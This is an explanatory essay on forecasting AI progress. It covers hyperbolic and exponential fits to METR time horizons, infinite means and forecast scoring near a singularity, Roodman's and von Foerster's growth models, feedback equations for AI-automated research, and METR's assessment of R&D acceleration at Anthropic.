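A hyperbola reaches infinity at a finite date, while a changepoint forecast with a limited number of breaks is finite at every date. A forecaster who gives the hyperbola even a small weight has to decide how to average an infinite value with a finite one.

### Endless doublings in a finite time

In March 2025, soon after METR published its first time horizons, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo suggested in a comment that each doubling might take 10% less time than the last. This is the shrinking-doublings curve with s = 10%, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten times the length of the first. (If d is the first doubling and S the total, everything after d is a copy of the whole series at 90% of its length, so S = d + 0.9S and S = 10d.)

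The same argument applies after every doubling, so the time left until the curve reaches infinity is always ten times the length of the next doubling. If the first doubling takes 7 months, 24 months remain after a thousandfold increase and 8.5 months after a millionfold increase.

Kokotajlo said his calculations with another forecaster, Eli Lifland, pointed to artificial general intelligence in 2028. One of the METR paper's authors basically agreed with the reasoning but replied that the forecast relies heavily on priors, since each doubling might be 10% or 20% shorter than the last. If the first doubling began in March 2025 and took seven months, the curve would reach infinity in January 2031 at 10% and in February 2028 at 20%.

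### Means, medians and thresholds

If one of the curves may have reached infinity by the forecast date, the combined forecast has an infinite mean, whether that curve's weight is 10% or one in a billion. Averaging logarithms doesn't help, because the expected logarithm is also infinite if there is any chance that the curve has reached infinity (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *The Singularity Has a Distribution*).

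Suppose a forecaster gives an exponential 90% and a hyperbola 10%. The exponential grows by three doublings a year, with a standard deviation of half a doubling a year. The hyperbola also needs four months for its next doubling, but each later one takes 10% less time, so it becomes infinite after 40 months. To keep things simple, its parameters are known exactly. The table shows growth as a multiple of today's level:

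| Years ahead | Hyperbola alone | Combined mean | Combined median | Combined 95th percentile | Chance of at least thousandfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8.7 | 8.4 | 14 | under 1% |
| 2 | 415 | 115 | 70 | 415 | under 1% |
| 3 | 3.8 million | 380,000 | 590 | 3.8 million | 33% |
| 4 | infinite | infinite | 5,000 | infinite | 86% |

At three years, the hyperbola accounts for more than 99% of the mean. At four years, 10% of the probability is at infinity, so the mean is infinite and useless. The combined median is the exponential's 56th percentile (0.5/0.9), which is only a little above the exponential's median of 4,100. It would become infinite only if the probability of infinity reached 50%. Threshold probabilities can also still be calculated, because an infinite value counts as above any threshold.

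The dates at which the curves cross a given threshold also stay finite, because a hyperbola passes every threshold before its singularity. Here the hyperbola reaches thousandfold growth after 26 months, compared with 40 months for the exponential's central forecast, and billionfold growth after 38 months, compared with 120.

The mean forecast can be infinite even when every curve in it stays finite. If an analyst fits an exponential with the usual vague priors and estimates the size of the errors from the data, the forecast for the logarithm of the quantity follows a Student-t distribution. Its tails are heavy enough to make the mean of the quantity itself infinite.

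### What the data say about the singularity date

A quantity that is still finite has not yet reached its singularity, so each month that passes rules out part of the prior on the singularity date.

Suppose the prior spreads the date evenly over the ten years from January 2025, and the hyperbola starts with a weight of 10%. After two years, a fifth of that prior is gone. If the measurements otherwise fit both curves equally well, the hyperbola's weight falls to

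0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9) = 8.2%,

and its average singularity date moves from January 2030 to January 2031. After five years, the weight is 5.3% and the average date is July 2032. The predicted date recedes by six months a year, even if the forecaster learns nothing about whether growth is speeding up.

To learn more, the forecaster has to measure the acceleration. A hyperbola's growth rate, k/(T − t), rises by k/(T − t)² a year. Dividing one by the other gives

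time to the singularity = growth rate / yearly increase in the growth rate.

In the twelve-point series with a hidden bend, the growth rate in the middle of the window is 2 doublings a year and rises by 0.6 a year. A hyperbola with the same bend becomes infinite 3.3 years after that midpoint. If the curvature is one standard error lower, this takes nearly 12 years, and if it is one standard error higher, 1.9 years. If the curvature is two standard errors lower, the curve bends downward and has no singularity.

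Moss encountered this problem in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, where the posterior for the singularity date stayed close to the prior. Any date reported from such a fit would mostly reflect the analyst's assumption. The result is not evidence against a singularity either. Plotting the prior next to the posterior makes it easy to see how little the data changed the date.

The mean waiting time can be infinite too. In the growth-exponent equation, the wait is 1/((p − 1)g), where g is the current growth rate, so values of the exponent p just above 1 give very long waits. If the prior density is positive at p = 1, the probability of waiting longer than t falls only as 1/t, too slowly for the mean to be finite. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a current doubling time of 4.5 months and a prior based on published estimates of how strongly AI progress feeds back into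 AI research. The prior gives a 74% chance of a singularity. If one occurs, the median wait is 17 months, with a 15% chance of more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten.

With a 1/t tail, if the singularity has not happened after a long time t, the chance that it takes at least s longer is about t/(t + s), which is the formula for Lindy's law.

### Scoring a forecast after its singularity date

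Suppose an analyst fits a hyperbola to data up to 2024, the fitted singularity falls in 2025, and a finite measurement arrives in 2026. A forecast based only on that best-fitting curve gave the measurement a probability of zero, so its log score is minus infinity, however well it predicts later measurements. In August 2025 a forecaster fitted hyperbolas with exponents of 1, 2 and 3 to METR's horizons, and all three have failed in this way.

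A forecast that averages over possible singularity dates loses fewer points than one that uses a single date that turns out to be too early. If 30% of the posterior probability is on singularity dates before the measurement, the probability density for the measurement is multiplied by 0.7, which lowers the score by 0.36 points. The score falls further if the remaining curves predict values that are too high. In a combined forecast that gives the hyperbola a 10% weight, the hyperbola's failure lowers the score by at most 0.11 points compared with using the other curves alone.

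Software can hide a curve's failure after the date t₀, when it reaches infinity. Past t₀, Epoch AI's hyperbola, a + b/(t₀ − t), gives a finite number below a, which a program would score as an ordinary low forecast. With a fractional exponent, a program may return an error and skip the observation, which makes the curve score better than it should. The analyst should instead set every prediction after t₀ to infinity and keep the observation in the test.

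Once one curve reaches infinity, any average that gives it weight is also infinite, and so is the squared error. The continuous ranked probability score, which compares a whole forecast distribution with the outcome, is also infinite if the forecast puts any probability on infinity. The log score of an averaged forecast stays finite, as do scores for the probability of passing a threshold.

### Ceilings, minimum doubling times and random dates

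A forecaster who wants a finite mean can add a ceiling to the hyperbola, but the ceiling then determines the mean. In the two-curve example, the hyperbola contributes about 100,000 to the four-year mean if the ceiling is a million times today's level, and about 100 billion if it is a trillion times today's level. The median is the same in both cases.

Another repair is to set a minimum length for the doublings. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a reason to expect such a minimum. When AI systems build better AI systems, growth can reach infinity only if the time each round takes, called the generation time, rapidly approaches zero. If no doubling in the example takes less than a month, the accelerating curve grows about 2.4 billionfold in four years. With a minimum of two months, it grows 1.6 millionfold. The mean therefore still depends heavily on the minimum, which the data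 cannot determine.

Li and colleagues show that in their model, any fixed delay before an improvement starts to speed up research prevents capability from reaching infinity at a finite date. With a three-month delay and their central parameters, the logarithm of capability eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, which is still faster than any exponential.

In another version of the model, without a delay, improvements arrive at random and each doubles capability. Capability still reaches infinity at a finite date, but that date is random. The expected doubling time starts at 4.5 months and shrinks by 24% with each doubling. The singularity is expected in 19 months, with a 90% interval from about 10 to 32 months. Even when the parameters are known, the standard deviation stays at 37% of the expected time remaining as the date approaches.

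### Roodman's model of world output

David Roodman, a researcher then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had hoped that randomness would make a singularity possible but not inevitable. The model in Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, is

dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY) dt + σ√(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW.

Y is gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The first term describes reinvested output, where s is the investment rate and B measures how strongly growth increases with the size of the economy, so the growth exponent is p = 1 + B. A negative δ represents depreciation. The last term adds random shocks of size σ, so a plague or an early invention can affect all later output.

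Roodman's preferred data run from 10,000 BCE, when output was about $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, to 2019, when it was $73.6 trillion. The earliest figure is an estimated four million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400. The fit gives a B of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05.

Starting from 2019, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a standard error of 8 years on that median. The probability that it never does is about 10⁻⁶⁹. Starting from 10,000 BCE, the median is 1527, but individual histories vary widely. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman's less technical account, shows 20 simulated histories. Output becomes infinite by 3000 BCE in one and is still finite in 5000 CE in others.

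The median also depends on the data. It falls between 2041 and 2060 if the data include annual figures after 1950 or go back to a million BCE. Fitting the model to world population instead gives a median of 2175.

Roodman also found systematic errors. When the model forecasts each observation from earlier data only, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 is surprisingly high, and output in recent decades is surprisingly low. The 2047 singularity date likewise implies faster growth than the world has had recently. Ignoring the random shocks, a singularity 28 years after 2019 with B = 0.55 implies growth in 2019 of 1/(0.55 × 28), or about 6.5% a year. But world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is only about 3.6% a year. Starting the equation from that rate would delay the singularity to around 2069.

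Roodman treats the infinity as a sign that the model has left the range where it is accurate, not as a forecast, because innovations take time to spread, natural resources run down and people change their behaviour. When he added depletable resources to a version of the model with several inputs, output shot up and then collapsed. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than standard growth theory suggests, and that it could grow explosively or shrink.

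### Infinite population on 13 November 2026

For their 1960 hyperbola, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot used 24 estimates of world population covering almost two thousand years:

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99.

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" fitted world population estimates with a curve that reaches infinity on that date. The curve's typical error was about 7%, and the paper gave the date an uncertainty of 5.5 years. It also calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30, so the estimate seemed to be converging. But such error ranges assume that the curve is right and don't include the possibility that the singularity never happens.

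The predicted date has passed, with a little over 8 billion people alive, but the forecast did well for a long time. Umpleby's 1987 article in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway between the year of the forecast and the predicted date. *End of the world in 2026?* reports that population fell behind the curve around 2000. For 2010 the formula gives 10.9 billion people, while the actual number was about 7 billion.

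The growth rate diverged from the curve much earlier than the total did. The formula's growth rate is 0.99 divided by the years remaining, which gives 1.7% in 1968, 2.1% in 1980 and 3% in 1994. Actual growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since halved, so from about 1980 the curve's growth rate was higher than any the population has ever reached. The total still matched the curve in 1994 because the population had grown faster than the curve in the 1960s, and a lower growth rate takes decades to noticeably affect the total.

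*End of the world in 2026?* attributes the formula's error to its neglect of finite resources. The fall in fertility is a better explanation. In *1960*, Alexander (2019) describes the feedback loop behind the curve, in which more people produce more technology, which supports more people. This loop broke when population growth slowed. Two thousand years of data could not have revealed the break because it had not yet happened.

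### Infinite output and infinite time horizons

A physical quantity cannot be infinite. Open Philanthropy lists infinite output in finite time among the objections to models of explosive growth, and Roodman notes that energy from the sun and the earth's interior limits what the economy can produce. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* replies that a model can be useful over a limited range. A hyperbola will probably stop fitting earlier than an exponential would, but not necessarily at a lower level, since it may rise by many orders of magnitude in a short time. On this view, the forecaster should use the curve for thresholds within that range and ignore its predictions near the singularity.

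A time horizon is different, because it can be infinite while the AI model's abilities remain limited. Some forecasters even argue that general AI would have an infinite horizon by definition. METR's formula shows what that would mean. If a model succeeds on 60% of one-hour tasks, its 50% horizon is

1.5^(1/β) hours,

where β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is 1.6 hours if β is 0.86, 58 hours if β is 0.1 and over 3,300 hours if β is 0.05. If β reaches zero, the horizon is infinite, but the model still fails on 40% of tasks of every length.

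An infinite horizon is coherent, but no test could confirm it directly, because nobody can time a person on a task that takes a thousand years. A forecaster can still assign it a probability separate from that of a very long horizon.

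## Turning arguments about AI feedback loops into priors on the curve

When the measurements don't determine the shape of the curve, a long-range forecast depends on what the forecaster believes about the causes of AI progress. Forecasters give two main reasons to expect acceleration, and often fail to separate them. The first is that long tasks may require few skills beyond those needed for shorter ones, so time horizons could accelerate even if research continued at a steady pace. The second is that AI may speed up the work of building better AI.

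The two arguments have different implications for *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If long tasks need few new skills, each doubling of the horizon takes a smaller increase in effective compute than the last. If AI speeds up research, effective compute itself grows faster and faster. A chart of horizons against time bends upward in both cases, so we can't use it to tell them apart.

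### Whether longer tasks need new skills

Going from a one-second horizon to a one-day horizon multiplies it by about 86,000, similar to going from one year to 100,000 years. But the second step may be much easier. A model that can already plan a year-long project, check its own work and recover from mistakes might need to learn little else. In that case, doublings would come faster as horizons grew.

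Jacob Hilton, who works on AI alignment theory, gives less than 5% weight to a superexponential fit to METR's 50% horizons (*Jacob Hilton's Shortform*). He thinks horizons will probably accelerate eventually because of AI's effect on AI research, but that the existing measurements provide almost no evidence about when or how.

Hilton has a simpler explanation for the rapid growth of 2024 and 2025. Developers had just begun to train reasoning models with large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its own attempts. They started with little computing power and could increase it very quickly, but only until it cost about as much as older methods. Another new technique might bring another burst of growth, but the size of one burst doesn't show how often bursts happen.

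Hilton also gives a theoretical reason to expect an exponential. A task twice as long gives a model feedback half as often, so training for it should take about twice as much compute. If compute grows exponentially, horizons should too. Hilton suspects that very long projects do need new skills, since a project of ten million person-years also requires someone to combine ten enormously complicated parts.

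A member of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, replied that they mostly agreed about the data. The group's original forecast had given exponential and superexponential growth equal weight for conceptual reasons rather than because of the fit. The main disagreement was about skills. The forecaster found it extremely unintuitive that going from one million years to ten million could take as much effective compute as going from one hour to ten.

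This is a disagreement about priors. Moving someone from 5% to 50% takes a Bayes factor of 19, far more than a short, noisy series can usually provide. The following year barely tested the two views either, because their forecasts for it differ by less than the error on a single model's horizon. Hilton suggested forecasting one year ahead with the exponential trend of the past year. With the 135-day doubling time that ryan_greenblatt estimated for 2025, this method gives 2.7 doublings in the next twelve months. A curve whose doublings each take 10% less time than the last gives 3.0, and the 3.6-month doubling time reported in November 2026 gives 3.3.

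Hilton has since become less sure because of AI's results in mathematics, where the length of problem it can solve seems to have grown faster than exponentially. That would count against the assumption that human working time rises in step with the difficulty of training. But nobody has measured this growth carefully. Announced solutions over-represent problems that happen to suit AI, and the human time for an open problem depends on which mathematicians are trying to solve it. Epoch AI's mathematics index showed no similar acceleration, although an index and a time horizon can follow different curves.

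### Whether a general AI has an infinite horizon

A main author of the time-horizon paper, writing for METR, sees a good argument that artificial general intelligence would have an infinite horizon, since it could do any task a person can. If so, horizons would have to grow superexponentially at some point, because an exponential never reaches infinity.

METR's definition may not allow an infinite horizon. The horizon depends on an AI model's absolute success rate, not on whether the model does better than people. As long as that rate keeps falling towards zero as tasks get longer, the 50% horizon is finite. The success rate of METR's human testers also falls with task length. Hilton adds that no complex system is perfectly reliable. If a system succeeds on 99% of million-year tasks, it should succeed on only about 90% of tasks that consist of ten such tasks in a row. At that failure rate,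 its 50% horizon is about 69 million years.

The member of the AI Futures Project guessed, without much confidence, that the horizon would be infinite on an ideal set of tasks with no bugs or ambiguities. The real tasks have both, and longer ones probably have more. One participant in the discussion suggested that METR could also change its formula if some tasks proved impossible to complete reliably.

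Even if the horizon becomes infinite, we can't infer from that when the curve will bend. A forecaster who expects general AI by 2032 can conclude that horizons will accelerate before then, but can't also use that acceleration as a reason to expect general AI by 2032, because that would be circular.

### How one parameter moves the AI Futures forecast

The AI Futures Project's model represents the argument about skills as a number, the *doubling difficulty growth factor*, which describes how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon is than the last. One of the model's main outputs is the arrival date of the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading developer would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

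In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo put the current doubling time at four months and lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one year.

A simplified calculation shows how much the factor matters. Suppose the 80% horizon was 2.4 hours in February 2026, a fifth of Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon. If a working year is 2,000 hours, a one-year horizon is 9.7 doublings away and a three-year horizon 11.3. The next doubling takes four months, and effective compute grows at a constant rate. The table gives the waiting time in months:

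| Each doubling takes | One-year horizon | Three-year horizon | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% less time than the last | 18 | 18 | 20 |
| 10% less time | 26 | 28 | 40 |
| The same time | 39 | 45 | never |
| 10% more time | 61 | 77 | never |

If each doubling takes much less time than the last, the required horizon has little effect on the forecast date. Reducing the horizon from three years to one makes the date about six months earlier when the doubling time is constant, but less than one month earlier when each doubling takes 20% less time than the one before. According to METR, changing the factor by which doubling times shrink can move the Automated Coder's arrival in the full model from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data for estimating that factor.

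In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the modellers Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) call these disagreements and the unclear horizon requirement "huge weaknesses" of the method. They added two other ways to set the effective compute an Automated Coder would need, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up software engineers. They prefer the second, for which they assume that the speed-up minus one keeps doubling at a steady pace. This avoids the question of infinite horizons but requires another assumption about the shape of a curve.

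### The feedback equation

The argument about research is easier to express as an equation. Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much research work AI can do on a fixed stock of chips, and let R be the total research effort so far. Suppose

A = R^r.

Here r measures the returns to research, meaning the number of times the software level doubles when cumulative effort doubles. In earlier formulas, r stood for the growth rate.

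If AI does all the research and the number of chips stays the same, effort per unit time is proportional to A, so dR/dt = kA. The chain rule then gives

dA/dt = rR^(r−1) × kA.

Since R = A^(1/r), this becomes

dA/dt = rkA^(2−1/r).

This is the growth-exponent equation with p = 2 − 1/r. Growth is exponential if r = 1, slower than exponential if r is below 1, and hyperbolic if r is above 1. With r = 1, each doubling of A takes twice as much research as the last, but the AI also works twice as fast, so the doubling time stays the same. With r = 2, each doubling takes 29% less time than the one before.

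Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* reaches a similar equation from a standard theory of economic growth. Its exponent is 1 + λ − β. The number λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With λ = 1 and β = 1/r, the two equations agree. (Ord uses the letter r for the growth exponent itself, so values of r from different papers may not be comparable.)

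### From a prior on r to a prior on the growth exponent

Li, Gao and colleagues based their prior on published estimates of the feedback, and it implied a 74% chance of a singularity. A simple lognormal prior on r, with a median of 1.3 and a 90% interval from about 0.67 to 2.5, implies the same chance. This simple prior is an illustration, not a published estimate of r.

| Percentile | r | Growth exponent p | Each doubling of A takes |
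|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.78 | 0.72 | 22% longer than the last |
| 25th | 0.99 | 0.99 | about the same time |
| 50th | 1.30 | 1.23 | 15% less time |
| 75th | 1.70 | 1.41 | 25% less time |
| 90th | 2.17 | 1.54 | 31% less time |

The growth exponent p can't exceed 2, however large r is, but it has no lower limit. A flat prior over r is therefore not flat over p, and converting the density from r to p multiplies it by 1/(2 − p)².

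These figures assume that AI labour is all that research needs. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Suppose effort is proportional to labour^α × compute^(1−α), and compute stays fixed. The growth exponent falls to

p = 1 + α − 1/r,

so growth accelerates only if r is above 1/α.

| Weight of labour, α | r needed for acceleration | Probability under the example prior |
|---|---|---|
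| 1 | above 1 | 74% |
| 0.8 | above 1.25 | 54% |
| 0.5 | above 2 | 14% |

A forecaster's view on the compute bottleneck can therefore matter more than the uncertainty in r. Better software may also weaken that bottleneck by reducing the compute each experiment needs.

Partial automation has a similar effect. If AI does a share s of the research and a human workforce of constant size does the rest, a 1% rise in A raises total labour by only s%. Ignoring compute, the growth exponent at that moment is 1 + s − 1/r. With r = 1.3, AI would have to do more than 77% of the research before software grew faster than exponentially. Below that share, ideas get harder to find faster than AI speeds up research.

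Finally, a ceiling can end the acceleration long before growth stops. For a hyperbola with p = 1.23 slowed by an ordinary logistic term, the proportional growth rate peaks when the level reaches 19% of the ceiling. If the ceiling is 100 times today's level, this rate rises for only about four more doublings.

Ord lists many possible ceilings, such as the limits of silicon chips, of neural networks and of the available training data. The generation time of each round of improvement is another constraint. Designing a better script around a model may take seconds, better pretraining takes months, and a new chip-making technology can take decades. If generation times stop shrinking and each round still multiplies capability by the same factor, growth goes through four phases:

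1. exponential growth at the pace of human research;
2. superexponential growth while automation shortens the generation time;
3. faster exponential growth once the generation time reaches its minimum;
4. a slowdown as capability approaches its ceiling.

A forecaster who accepts this picture needs priors on when the second phase starts, how fast the third phase is, and how high the ceiling is, because a single constant p describes at most the second phase.

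### What data from before automation can show

Nearly all the published measurements come from the first phase, when developers kept hiring researchers and buying chips. If cumulative effort R grows exponentially at rate g, then A = R^r gives exponential software growth at rate rg for any r. A straight line on a log scale is therefore as compatible with r = 0.5 as with r = 2. Fitting a single growth exponent p to the whole series would pull p towards 1 and make the returns to research look more certain than they are.

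Data on research effort provide some information about r. Suppose cumulative research labour doubled every 12 months while software efficiency doubled every 9 months. Then r is 12/9, or 1.33, which implies an explosion under full automation. But if computing power for experiments grew even faster, and total effort including that compute doubled every 8 months, then r is 0.89 and the loop slows down. Even a good estimate of r applies to past research, and returns could change once AI has made the easier discoveries.

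Early acceleration would not be enough to identify the curve either. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% could be the start of a hyperbola or of a quadratic on a log scale. Ord's test for a singularity depends on the returns at every later level of capability, so measurements over a limited range cannot resolve it without further assumptions.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence so far about the second phase comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which reports on a review of Anthropic's internal data. The work took eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.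 METR said it would not be surprised by a factor nearer 1.3 or 3, a range based on judgement rather than calculated.

The main public measurement is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Analysis | Growth since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1–2.9 times |
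| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The lower figure for all developers may mean that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, so part of the speed-up would be measurement error. Anthropic may also tune its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump with no lasting change in pace, but that Anthropic's unreleased models make this hard to believe.

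METR tentatively guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR also thinks other factors probably contributed to the faster progress of late 2025. Outsiders can't check the 80% guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

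Doubling the overall pace of progress would take a much larger increase in research labour. Cotra estimates that algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast, because they are only one of the inputs to capability. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour would have to rise by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find brings the increase to roughly tenfold, close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff report informally.

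The assumption behind this large estimate also makes an explosion harder. Equal importance means α = 0.5, and a tenfold increase in labour means that AI does about 90% of the work. Together, these mean that growth accelerates at constant compute only if r is above 1/(0.5 × 0.9), or about 2.2. Under the example prior, the probability that r is that high is 9%. So AI can already be doing most of the research and doubling the pace of progress while the feedback loop is still too weak to keep growth accelerating.

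### Which link in the loop the assessment supports

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, likewise separates two conclusions, treating the assessment as strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research soon but only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating afterwards. Davidson divides the feedback loop into three links.

The first link is from more capable AI to more research labour. Davidson revised this link upward the most, because a moderate rise in the capability index seems to have produced a large rise in useful labour.

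The next link in the feedback loop runs from labour to total research effort. Progress roughly doubled although compute growth had not accelerated, which rules out the strictest views about compute bottlenecks. A bottleneck could still appear later, and some algorithms may be discoverable only at larger training scales.

The last link runs from effort to further gains in capability. Davidson raised the estimate of its strength only slightly. Some recent progress, such as from reinforcement learning, came because improvements were easier to find rather than because researchers did more work. Someone who doubts that AI caused the recent speed-up should therefore raise their estimate of this link instead.

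The feedback equation can include all three. Let a 1% rise in A raise research labour by κ%. With full automation and fixed compute, the growth exponent is then

p = 1 + κα − 1/r,

and growth accelerates if κ × α × r is above 1. Earlier calculations assumed κ = 1, but it could be higher if better software makes each AI researcher smarter as well as cheaper to run. With α = 0.8, raising κ from 1 to 1.3 increases the chance of acceleration from 54% to 77% under the example prior. Davidson thinks the outcome could still go either way. In a revised version six days later, Davidson made the conclusion about timing conditional on taking METR's report "at face value".

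The AI Futures Project reacted more strongly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They all now think an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Before the report, even Kokotajlo, who expected such an AI soonest, gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

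### Using each observation only once

A forecaster counts the same evidence twice by raising the prior on acceleration after reading METR's assessment and then fitting curves to scores that include the same models. Suppose acceleration had a 30% probability beforehand, and the recent models' scores are three times as likely under acceleration as without it. The correct posterior is 56%, but applying the factor of 3 in both the prior and the likelihood gives 79%.

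Double counting is often hard to spot. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project added Opus 4.6's measured horizon to its data, which moved the forecast's starting point. Kokotajlo also shortened the horizon required for an Automated Coder because the model had impressed him so much. Both changes are justified if his impression came from something the horizon doesn't measure, such as how useful the model was in everyday work. If it came from the model's success on similar tasks, the same evidence shortened the forecast twice.

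If horizons bend upward, the bend supports both reasons to expect acceleration, namely that long tasks need few new skills and that AI is speeding up research. But if a forecaster attributes most of the bend to faster research, it is only weak evidence for the argument about skills. Measuring horizons against effective compute as well as time would help to separate the two effects.

The cleanest way to avoid counting evidence twice is to write down the prior before the first measurement in the series. A forecaster who has already seen the data can instead base the prior on separate evidence, such as research spending and experiments on how much AI speeds up researchers, and use the capability scores only in the likelihood. If both sources depend on the same AI models, a joint statistical model should include their shared errors. When a judgement rests partly on evidence that outsiders can't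 see, as METR's 80% does, the forecaster can only guess at the overlap and should report the forecast with and without that judgement.
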